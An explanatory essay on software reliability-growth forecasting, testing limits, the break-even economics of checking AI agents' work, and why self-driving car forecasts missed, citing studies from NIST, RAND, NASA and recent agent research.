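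Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in five years at Tesla amounts to one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. To sustain that pace, total use would have to grow tenfold for each nine under the 1/t law, or a hundredfold with α = 0.5. He was speaking from memory and gave no measurements, so his estimate is weak evidence for any particular curve. Under these curves, though, reliability gains nines at a steady rate only if use keeps growing. If a fleet on the 1/t law covered the same distance every year and reached two nines after one year, it would reach three after ten years and four after a hundred.

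Falling costs can drive the growth in use and so improve reliability. If the price of running an agent drops tenfold a year, as Altman estimated, a company with a fixed testing budget can buy about ten times as many runs each year. That would add a nine of reliability a year under the 1/t law, or half a nine with α = 0.5. The gain requires the cost of checking the runs to fall as well, and the test tasks to include the rare situations that cause trouble, because running the same 1,000 invoices ten times as often finds few new faults.

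### How well have the forecasts held up?

NIST describes Duane's model as "very successful" for industrial data, but that refers to how well it fits past tests. In software, no single model is accurate everywhere, and nobody can pick the best one in advance, but engineers can score each model on its earlier predictions for the same program to learn which, if any, to trust. Littlewood judged that this often gives accurate predictions when the tests resemble real use, and that later operation has confirmed some of them. He limited the claim to modest levels of reliability.

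The National Academies panel was much harsher. It accepted the models for planning how much testing a weapon system will need, and for tracking progress if their assumptions hold. It did not support using them to predict when a system will reach a required reliability without comprehensive validation first. It expected such validation to show regularly that the models can't predict "past the very near future". In its chapter on software, the panel wrote that they have "at best, limited use" for predicting future reliability.

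The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because Littlewood's method checks how well a model predicts the next few failures, whereas a deployment date may require extending the curve across several nines of reliability. Neither Littlewood nor the panel reports a hindcast over dozens of systems comparable to the one Nagy and colleagues ran for cost, and the panel's expectation of failure is also a judgement. The evidence for long-range reliability forecasts is therefore thinner and less encouraging than the evidence for cost forecasts.

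Changes to the system are one cause of error, because the models generally assume that only repairs happen between tests. In practice, programmers introduce new faults while removing old ones, and they add features. The panel notes that an improving system can look worse after each addition, because failures in the new part outweigh the improvement in the repaired parts. Littlewood adds that even a change in the repair team can interrupt a trend.

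This is a serious difficulty for AI agents, because when a developer replaces the underlying language model, every failure rate in the system may change on the same day, for better or worse. No curve fitted to earlier failures could have predicted the jump in coding agents that Karpathy described in February 2026. Repair also differs from repair in ordinary software, where the same input triggers the same fault every time until a programmer removes it. An agent may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next, and retraining it on one failure doesn't guarantee that the failure is gone.

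Changes in the conditions of use are just as damaging. In the panel's example, engineers test a machine in the cold, fix several faults, and then test it in the heat. Its measured reliability may fall even though its design has improved. The panel also found that a weapon's first test all too often produces more failures than its planners expected, sometimes more than they had allowed for the whole programme. Brady and colleagues saw the same thing in commercial software, where a new tester often quickly finds important faults in a program that another tester has finished testing.

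Defence planners allow for some of this gap. In one planning curve that the panel reproduces, the developers aim for 90 hours between failures by the end of testing, expect 81 hours in the first realistic trial, and need 65. That 10% allowance for realistic conditions may be reasonable for a vehicle on a test range. But Littlewood warned that there was no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, so planners have to base the allowance on experience with similar systems, which nobody yet has for a new kind of agent.

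A system may also stop improving. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes a pattern in which early failures decline, leaving a constant failure rate that further testing doesn't reduce. Littlewood raised the same possibility for a system whose repairs introduce faults as fast as they remove them. A straight line on Duane's chart doesn't reveal such a floor until the data reach it.

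### Proof without a forecast

A company that distrusts the forecast can wait until the system is finished, then run it unchanged on realistic tasks and count the failures. This requires no assumption about how reliability will grow.

If an agent fails with probability p on each task, it completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A run of n tasks without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood gives 4,600 as the number of faultless trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

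The test is affordable when the required reliability is moderate. The company with the invoice agent wanted no more than one wrong entry in 1,000, and 3,000 consecutive correct invoices would show this at 95% confidence. If a clerk checks each for $1, the test costs about $3,000. But the agent must be considerably better than required to have a good chance of passing. One that errs once in 1,000 invoices would pass only 5% of the time, while one that errs once in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time.

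The testing required grows in proportion to the reliability demanded, and for dangerous machines it becomes enormous. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 of them, or about 8.8 billion miles at the American rate.

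Testing takes even longer for aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still take 114 years to produce one failure, which is far too little data for a sound estimate.

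Reliability-growth models use the failures collected during repair as well as those in the final test, but they can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, fitted a trend to each of six experimental programs, assuming, as Musa and Okumoto did, that each repair cuts the failure rate by a constant percentage. One program improved extremely fast, with each repair reducing the failure rate about fourfold. By that trend, it would need only 23 repairs to be reliable enough for an aircraft, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

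Butler and Finelli found one exception. Testing takes far less time if a system receives very few inputs in operation and engineers can test it much faster than it normally runs. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough to expect a failure at the same level of reliability. Many agents work in separate tasks, and thousands of copies can run at once, so this exception may apply better to them than to flight control. Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

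Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system that has run for a certain time without failing has only an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. They start with no particular opinion about the failure rate, then give less weight to rates that fit the faultless run badly. The probability of surviving a further time t after a faultless run of t₀ is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which equals one half when t = t₀. A year of faultless work by an agent therefore implies an even chance of another faultless year and about a 9% chance of ten more.

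Littlewood recommends that assessors of safety-critical systems treat a program as new after any repair and start collecting this sort of evidence again, since the repair may have introduced a worse fault. Under this rule, the developer of a frequently updated agent would never accumulate a long record for any one version.

Cheaper computing has made extensive testing much easier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that engineers could now simulate very long tests on fast machines. The main doubts had become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also objected to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone is willing to pay for.

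### Use without proof

People do use systems whose reliability nobody has proved to the required level. The lack of proof is a reason to distrust claims about their reliability, but those claims may still be true. Airliner software must fail less than once in a billion hours, and regulators approve it largely on evidence that its developers followed good practice. Littlewood found no evidence that good practice guarantees such a rate, but he acknowledged that the later safety records of civil aircraft had borne out the claims made for them.

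Combining evidence and adding backup can also help, within limits. Running several separately written versions of a program and comparing their answers improves reliability, but by less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. In experiments that Littlewood describes, the versions tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because their programmers made similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

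A simple back-up is more promising. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain backs up its main protection system, which has 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired one. Littlewood considers a similar arrangement in which the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing any fault. If the two probabilities are independent, the combined system fails at most once in a million demands, even if a faulty back-up fails whenever the main system does. Nobody could have shown that figure directly by testing. An agent that pays invoices could be backed up by a short, fixed program that blocks any payment above the amount on the purchase order, though this program would not catch an invoice charged to the wrong account.

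The engineers at Sizewell tested the main system intensively, but the tests didn't represent the demands of real operation closely enough to support a direct statistical claim. Experts concluded that the evidence as a whole justified claiming a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 originally required. The assessors then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was good enough. Littlewood and Strigini recommend being open about such choices. If nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, regulators can refuse the system, or accept a less demanding target for its first years of use and defend that as a decision about acceptable risk.

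## When is a cheap agent that sometimes fails worth using?

The assessors at Sizewell had to decide what failure rate the plant could tolerate. A company that is considering an agent can often work out its own answer in money. The agent is worth using if the whole cost of its work, mistakes included, is lower than the cost of having a person do it:

A + C + f·d·H + f·(1 − d)·D < H

A is the price of one attempt, C is the cost of checking it, and H is the cost of having a person do the same task. The agent fails on a share f of its tasks, and a checker catches a share d of those failures. A person redoes each task with a caught failure at cost H, and each uncaught failure does damage D.

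Suppose a shipping company pays a clerk $50 to prepare a customs declaration. An agent prepares one for $5 and gets 90% of them right. A clerk checks each for $10 and catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each wrong declaration that gets through costs the company $500 in fees and delays. For 100 declarations, the attempts and checks cost $1,500. Ten are wrong. The clerk redoes eight of them for $400, and the other two cost $1,000. The total is $2,900, or $29 a declaration, which is less than the clerk's $50, so the agent is worth using.

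If the cargo is a dangerous chemical and a wrong declaration brings a $10,000 fine, the same agent costs $219 a declaration. Solving the inequality for the failure rate gives

f < (H − A − C) / (d·H + (1 − d)·D)

which is 35/2,040, or about 1.7%. The agent needs a success rate of about 98.3%. If it were free, the limit would be 40/2,040, and it would still need 98.0%.

If the failure rate halves every year, it will take about two and a half years to fall from 10% to the 1.7% threshold. Making the agent free today would bring that date forward by only ten weeks. Price matters much more when a mistake costs $500. An agent that charged $30 an attempt would cost $54 in all, slightly more than the clerk. Its price would have to drop below $26, which would take about three weeks if it fell tenfold a year, Altman's rate. Closing the same gap by reducing failures would take six months.

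The choice depends on price when mistakes cost little, and on reliability when they are expensive and hard to spot. If expensive mistakes are easy to spot, the choice again depends on price. If the clerk caught 98% of wrong declarations, the 90% agent would cost about $40 per declaration even with the $10,000 fine.

### When can the company stop checking?

The check has to pay for itself too. It costs C on every task, and each failure it catches saves the damage minus the price of redoing the work. It is worth keeping only while

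f·d·(D − H) > C

The table shows the success rate above which the agent is worth using with a check, and the rate above which the check is no longer worth its cost.

| Damage per uncaught failure | Worth using with a check, at $5 an attempt | Worth using with a check, if free | Check no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 75% | 71.4% | 97.2% |
| $2,000 | 92.0% | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| $10,000 | 98.3% | 98.0% | 99.87% |
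| $100,000 | 99.83% | 99.80% | 99.99% |

The condition for dropping the check doesn't depend on the agent's price. A cheaper agent can make supervised use pay off sooner, but it brings unsupervised use closer only indirectly, for instance if the savings fund more test runs. If the failure rate starts at 10% and halves every year, the company would stop checking after about two years for ordinary cargo and after more than six for the chemicals.

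The switch to using an agent may be abrupt. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice from the worker's side. In the model, delegating twice as many tasks doubles both the gain and the loss, so it is best to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny improvement in the agent can move a worker from doing the job by hand to delegating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports a similar jump in an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked financial summaries against the companies' official filings. Under the costs set in the reviewer's instructions, a full check was worthwhile once more than 4.5% of summaries contained an error. The reviewer checked either every figure or none in 96% of reviews, and it switched to checking every figure somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. This was one model following stated costs, but a company with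 a written checking policy might well behave the same way.

### People make mistakes too

The calculation so far leaves out clerks' mistakes. If clerks get 1% of the chemical declarations wrong, the expected fine adds $100 to the cost of each one, bringing it to $150. The agent then breaks even at 93.6% success, counting the mistakes clerks make when they redo its failures. If clerks get 2% wrong, the threshold drops to 89.3%, so the 90% agent is worth using.

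That comparison favours the agent, because a colleague could check the clerk's declarations as well. With the same $10 check, a clerk who errs 1% of the time costs about $81 a declaration, and the agent must get 96.9% of declarations right to match that.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Consultants working without AI took 38 minutes, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those who used GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes, but only 60% got it right. Lijo re-analysed the experiment and calculated that the time saved was worth it only if someone could undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

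Few companies can make this calculation with real figures, because they don't know how well the old way of working performs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents that are already in use or on trial. Only 39% had compared their agent with the software or people it was meant to replace.

### Why checking stays expensive

Checking an agent's work usually takes a skilled person's time, which doesn't get cheaper when computing does. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, measured the cost of both doing and checking 220 professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes and cost $361 per task, while reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 produced its version for about 76 cents, 474 times cheaper than the expert. But once an expert had reviewed each version and redone every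 one that wasn't better than a professional's own, the process was only 1.18 times cheaper. Letting the model try repeatedly raised that to 1.63.

The older GPT-4o was even cheaper, at about a five-thousandth of the expert's cost. But using it cost more than having the expert work alone, because only 12.5% of its versions passed.

These figures understate the models' usefulness because graders judged many of the rejected versions usable. They also overstate it, since the calculation assumes that reviewers miss nothing. Less of the work by newer models will need to be redone. But as long as an expert reviews everything, even a free and perfect model can cut the cost only about fourfold, from $361 to $86.

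In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They point out that the first popular AI products made chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They also expect companies to release unchecked work where checking is too expensive, because the company keeps the savings while others bear part of the harm. Such a company would use a smaller D in the break-even calculation than society would.

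Checking takes less time as agents become more reliable, but the time falls slowly. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. A worker who checks for the optimal time then saves a fixed number of minutes with each tenfold fall in the error rate, about 12 in Lijo's example. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% therefore saves no more time than raising it from 99% to 99.9%, provided that checking is still worthwhile at 99.9%. While checking remains worthwhile, the worker misses the same number of errors per 100 tasks however reliable the agent is, because they spend less time checking a better one. Customers would get work faster, but it would be no more accurate. This result depends on how the chance of finding an error is assumed to fall over time, and Lijo found that it does not hold under some other assumptions.

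Companies can also have people check a smaller share of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%.

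The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This fits the calculation, because a company can usually undo a code change easily and so can check it lightly. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects, including code that becomes harder to maintain.

### How much does a check catch?

The example assumes that the clerk catches 80% of mistakes, which may be optimistic. Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, according to a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In a trial described in the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. If the clerk catches a third, the agent's cost per declaration rises from $29 to $50, which eliminates the saving. With the $10,000 fine,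 the agent would need to succeed 99.5% of the time.

People checking an agent's work may not realise what they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign. Those who overlooked the defects were often highly confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used a better display of the agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. The display therefore lowered C but left d almost unchanged.

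Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal work, notes that a lawyer can look up a citation to check that it exists, but nothing in a draft shows that it leaves out a relevant ruling. The only way to find the gap is to redo the research. A full check then costs as much as having a person do the work, so no agent that needs one can pass the break-even test, however cheap it is.

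If AI did the checking, C would fall with the price of computing. AI checking works best when the checker can compare a result with a trusted source. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that showed the error.

It works much worse without such a source. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. Their comments were mostly about surface problems like formatting and broken references, while people often noticed that something was missing. Adding more AI reviewers helps little if they share blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes. AI reviewers also don't seem to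 have relieved programmers so far. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up.

### Narrowing, declining and handing over

A company whose agent falls short of the threshold can still use it for part of the work. Suppose 60% of the chemical declarations are routine, and the agent gets 99% of those right but only 90% overall. Using the agent costs about $35 per routine declaration, including expected fines. If clerks do the rest, the average cost per declaration drops from $50 to about $41.

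In Pan and colleagues' survey, about 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, which leaves fewer chances to go wrong than a long task does. In 16 of their 20 case studies, the agent followed a sequence of steps that its developers had laid out. Some teams instead limited the damage that errors could do, for example by letting an agent diagnose faults in a live system but not change anything.

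Narrowing requires the company to know in advance which tasks are easy. Alternatively, the agent can attempt every task and decline those it rates as doubtful. If it declines 20 of every 100 chemical declarations, the average cost is about $43 when those 20 include nine of the ten it would have got wrong, and $84 when they include only seven. The benefit depends on how well the agent identifies its likely errors.

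DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best rule for an agent whose work nobody checks. The agent should hand a task to a person when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the person's cost to the cost of an error. That threshold is 90% for the ordinary cargo and 99.5% for the chemicals. They also tested eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The models were right 75% to 80% of the time on average, but behaved as if their accuracy were anywhere from 76% to 97%. One small model learned to apply the rule almost perfectly when the researchers told it how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it made the right choice only about 84% of the time.

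Tests can also overstate how often an agent will ask for help. Every model in *DelegationBench* (2026) stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action.

Handing tasks to people takes up their time, which many agents may need at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent that lacks information may do better to keep searching for it than to wait for the person. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited how many answers experts reviewed by having a second model score its confidence in each one. Experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the others, which tests whether the scores are reliable.

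This division of work may last. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, because the last points of accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones. The paper estimates that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of image-recognition labour, measured by pay, and most of that only partially. The share rises sharply when many firms use the same system and split its development cost. Firms already share language models this way, so the 11% is probably a poor guide to agents, but the argument about the last points of accuracy still applies.

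### What supervised use teaches

Supervised use also produces the data that reliability growth depends on, because each check records whether the agent succeeded. The value of the day's work covers the cost of these checks, whereas a company that only tests its agent pays for them without getting any finished declarations. The break-even condition therefore also determines when this data starts to accumulate. The agent for ordinary cargo can start learning from its mistakes now, but the one for chemicals isn't yet worth using.

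The company might choose to start early anyway. At 97% success, the chemicals agent costs about $76 a declaration, $26 more than the clerk, so the company would lose about $262,000 on ten thousand declarations. If that experience brought the agent to 99.9%, the company could drop the check and pay about $15 a declaration, including expected fines. It would then recover the loss within 7,500 declarations. Governments that subsidised early solar panels made a similar bet that costs would fall. Cheaper attempts make such a bet easier to justify because they reduce the initial loss.

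The company can also use the record to decide when to stop checking. For the chemicals, the failure rate must be below about 0.13%. If the clerk catches 80% of failures, showing this takes about 3,000 declarations in a row in which the clerk finds nothing wrong, by the rule of three. If the clerk catches only a third, the same clean record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, and the company could stop checking too early.

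People seem to supervise less closely as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. New models came out in the same months, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from experience.

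Experience can also be of limited use. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because a newer one broke their agent, so part of what they had learned applied to only one version. The agent's record becomes less accurate when reviewers are overloaded, because work they approve with hardly a look counts as a success whether or not it was right. And an agent confined to routine declarations learns little about unusual ones, just as robotaxis limited to certain areas learn little about others.

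The number of people who can check an agent's work may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so a company that automates this work trains fewer people who could later check the agent. The experts it still has turn their knowledge into training data for the agent, which reduces the need for them. The argument is theoretical, and a shortage would depend on whether agents learn from the experts before the experts retire.

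## Why did self-driving cars arrive later than forecast?

Google started building self-driving cars in 2009. Its project, now the Alphabet company Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In between, engineers, executives and analysts predicted dates for such a service and for the mass use they expected to follow. Most of the dates were too early, some by a few years and others by more than a decade. We can use public evidence from that period on the cars' price and failure rate to examine which one held deployment back, and whether the forecasters had looked at either.

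### A bet made in 2010

In November 2010 the technology journalist Timothy Lee and the writer Ryan Avent argued on Twitter about whether Avent's infant daughter would ever need to learn to drive. They agreed on a $500 bet, and *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) gives the terms. Lee bet that on her 16th birthday, in March 2026, nobody without a driving licence would be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. For Avent to win, the trip had to be legal, and nobody could help to guide the car from inside or remotely. The car also had to be on general sale or available as a taxi, which ruled out prototypes and limited trials.

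Lee expected to win because cars would struggle with fog, ice and the many unusual situations on real roads, and because the time needed to turn a prototype into a product is "almost always longer than people expect". A car failure can kill, unlike a dropped phone call. Lee also thought that juries would punish carmakers even if their cars were safer than human drivers, and that timid regulators would slow approval. Lee expected the legal delays to follow the technical ones, because lawmakers would not start serious work until prototypes had safety records similar to those of human drivers.

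The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). He and Avent discussed the result on *AI Summer*, Lee's podcast with the policy analyst Dean Ball. According to the episode's notes, Lee was "right for the wrong reasons" because he had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but logistics and a long tail of unusual situations did more to slow Waymo.

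That verdict is a little harsh on Lee, whose first argument in 2010 was about the long tail. He made a different mistake, which the bet didn't test, when he doubted that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s. Passengers in Phoenix were riding in them by 2020. Avent lost the bet partly because of the route and the ban on remote help.

### The forecasts and what happened

Most of the famous forecast dates came from companies that were building self-driving cars or hoped to use them. Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and Chris Urmson led its self-driving team. General Motors (GM) bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, Ford later backed another start-up, Argo AI, and John Zimmer co-founded the ride-hailing company Lyft. Among outsiders, the engineers' association IEEE published its members' expectations, and the think tank RethinkX modelled a rapid end to private car ownership. The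 table also includes a wager from a 2012 personal blog post, *Baby You Can Drive My Car*.

| Forecaster and occasion | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avent, bet with Lee, 2010 | A licence-free trip from Washington to Philadelphia by March 2026 | Avent lost |
| Brin, at the signing of California's self-driving law, 2012 | "Ordinary people" will experience it within five years | Public driverless rides began in Phoenix in 2020 |
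| IEEE members, 2012 | Up to 75% of cars on the road by 2040 | Still open |
| *Baby You Can Drive My Car*, 2012 | 60% of American car owners have a car that mostly or fully drives itself by 2032 | Still open |
| Urmson, TED talk, 2015 | His 11-year-old son should not need a licence in four and a half years | Missed |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, interview with *Fortune*, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Missed |
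| Ford, press announcement, August 2016 | High-volume driverless cars in ride services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022 |
| Zimmer, online essay, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| RethinkX, report, 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles in shared driverless electric cars within ten years of approval, by 2030 | Still open, and far off |
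| GM, investor briefing, November 2017 | Large driverless fleets in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Musk, Tesla investor day, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first paid rides came in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

### What the forecasters extrapolated

These dates came mainly from demonstrations and the speed of early work, and few came from a cost curve or a failure curve. Musk told a conference in March 2015 that he almost regarded autonomous driving as "a solved problem", and that Tesla knew what to do and would be there in a few years. When Brin spoke in 2012, Google had recently announced 300,000 miles of tests without an accident under computer control.

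The 2012 blogger argued from the same tests that the technology "ALREADY EXISTS", because Google's cars had driven almost 200,000 miles and the only accident was another driver's fault. But that distance was too short to show that they were safe. In the four cities covered by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), human drivers have about one police-reportable crash every 250,000 miles. At that rate, an ordinary driver would have at most one crash in 200,000 miles about four times out of five. Google's cars also had someone at the wheel who took over near pedestrians and cyclists, as Lee had pointed out in 2010, so the record reflected the combined performance of the software and the person.

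Demonstrations are misleading because they are too short to reveal most rare mistakes. If a car makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 miles, a ten-mile demonstration goes perfectly 99% of the time and leaves the passenger convinced, much as Karpathy was in Palo Alto. In September 2026 Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California, and its rides there average a little over four miles. Cars with that error rate would make more than 200 serious mistakes a day over that many rides.

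The forecasts used costs mostly to show how large the business would become. GM told investors that ride-hailing cost about $2.50 a mile and that driverless cars would bring this below $1 by 2025. Zimmer argued that owning a car that is parked 96% of the time is a waste of money. RethinkX came closest to a pure cost forecast. It predicted mass adoption because shared driverless trips would be four to ten times cheaper per mile than a new car. But its ten-year countdown began when regulators approved the cars, and that date could not be predicted from a cost curve. Musk forecast a million robotaxis because Tesla had already sold the cars and could cheaply copy software to them. He said "the fleet wakes up with an over-the-air update", which would have been right if the software had been ready.

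None of these forecasters stated the current and required failure rates and estimated how long it would take to get from one to the other. Urmson, who saw the failures every day, came closest to the reliability view. One example in his 2015 talk was a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road, which no engineer would have thought to plan for. A year later he told an audience in Texas that self-driving cars might take three years or thirty to arrive, depending on the place, because they would come first where roads were easy and the weather was good. His estimate became less precise as he learned more, but it matched what followed better than any date in the table.

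### Prices fell, and the drivers stayed

The early cars were expensive. Press reports in 2012 put the equipment on one of Google's cars at about $150,000, nearly half of which paid for the lidar, a rotating laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding objects.

Even so, the price did not keep the cars from carrying passengers. Spread over five years of taxi work, $150,000 comes to $30,000 a year, which is less than the cost of the at least two drivers needed to run a taxi for two shifts a day. A company with a car that could drive safely on its own would have had good reason to use it at 2012 prices.

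The price of lidar then fell steeply, but the cars still had people at the wheel. In January 2017 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said that the company had cut the cost of its main lidar by 90%, from about $75,000 to $7,500. Waymo launched a paid service in Phoenix at the end of 2018, but nearly all of its cars still had a safety driver, an employee ready to take over. It didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020.

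Watching a trip takes a safety driver as long as driving it, so supervised rides could not become profitable however far the machine's price fell. This left Waymo no profitable stage of supervised use to learn from. Owners of private cars supervise for free, so Tesla and others could sell driver assistance for years before anyone could sell a driverless ride.

Reliability improved over the same period. Companies that test in California must report disengagements, when the software hands control to the safety driver or the driver takes over. Google's cars had one about every 1,200 miles in the state in 2015, and Waymo's had one about every 30,000 miles in 2020. The measure is rough because companies decide for themselves which takeovers to report, but it improved as deployment advanced, and Waymo removed the driver when takeovers had become rare. Up to 2020, the failure rate determined when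 cars were deployed without a driver, at least for the leading company.

Tesla took the opposite route. Its cars rely on cameras alone because Musk considered lidar and radar too expensive, hard to scale and unnecessary for safety, according to Contrary Research's *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate*. Tesla in effect settled the cost first and hoped that data from millions of cars would make them reliable, while Waymo made its cars as reliable as it could and left the cost for later. Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public more than five years before Tesla, which started in Austin in January 2026 by removing the employee who had been riding in a few of its cars.

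Two companies are a small sample, and they differ in more than their sensors. Tesla may still catch up quickly if its software becomes reliable enough, because it already builds millions of cars. But the price argument against lidar has weakened since Musk first made it. In 2025, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai priced a lidar sensor for ordinary cars below $200, although robotaxis use more powerful units.

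### Law, money and the end of Cruise

Regulation explains less of the delay than Lee expected. Lawmakers acted before the cars matched human drivers, and Brin made his forecast at the signing of a California law passed while the technology was still experimental. Arizona's governor welcomed tests in 2015, and a March 2018 order expressly covered cars with nobody inside. Waymo still took two and a half years after that order to open its driverless service to everyone in Phoenix, so the law did not cause that delay.

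California was slower. Its utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, did not let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour until August 2023. Waymo still needs approval to expand within the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) describes an August 2026 approval that covers 18 counties, up from the five on which the company had been reporting. Regulation probably delayed Waymo by months or a few years in particular cities, but it cannot explain why the forecasts of 2017, 2019 and 2020 failed, since they failed in Arizona as well.

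Investors gave up because the cars were late, so the lack of money was more a consequence of the delay than its cause. It did end several projects, which is why so few companies were left when the technology began to work. Uber gave away most of its self-driving unit in 2020, Lyft sold its own to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, and Argo closed in 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, explained that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off.

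Cruise got further than any of these. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The Cruise software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM ended its funding after spending more than $10 billion.

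Cruise's accident was a long-tail failure almost by definition, since engineers could have tested pulling over after a collision thousands of times without once having a person under the car. It also shows how much damage a single uncaught failure can do. Cruise lost its operating permits and, partly because of its lack of candour, its regulator's trust. Waymo kept operating in the same city under the same rules, which suggests that the authorities were responding to Cruise's failure and its handling of it, not halting driverless services in general.

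### Robotaxis in late 2026

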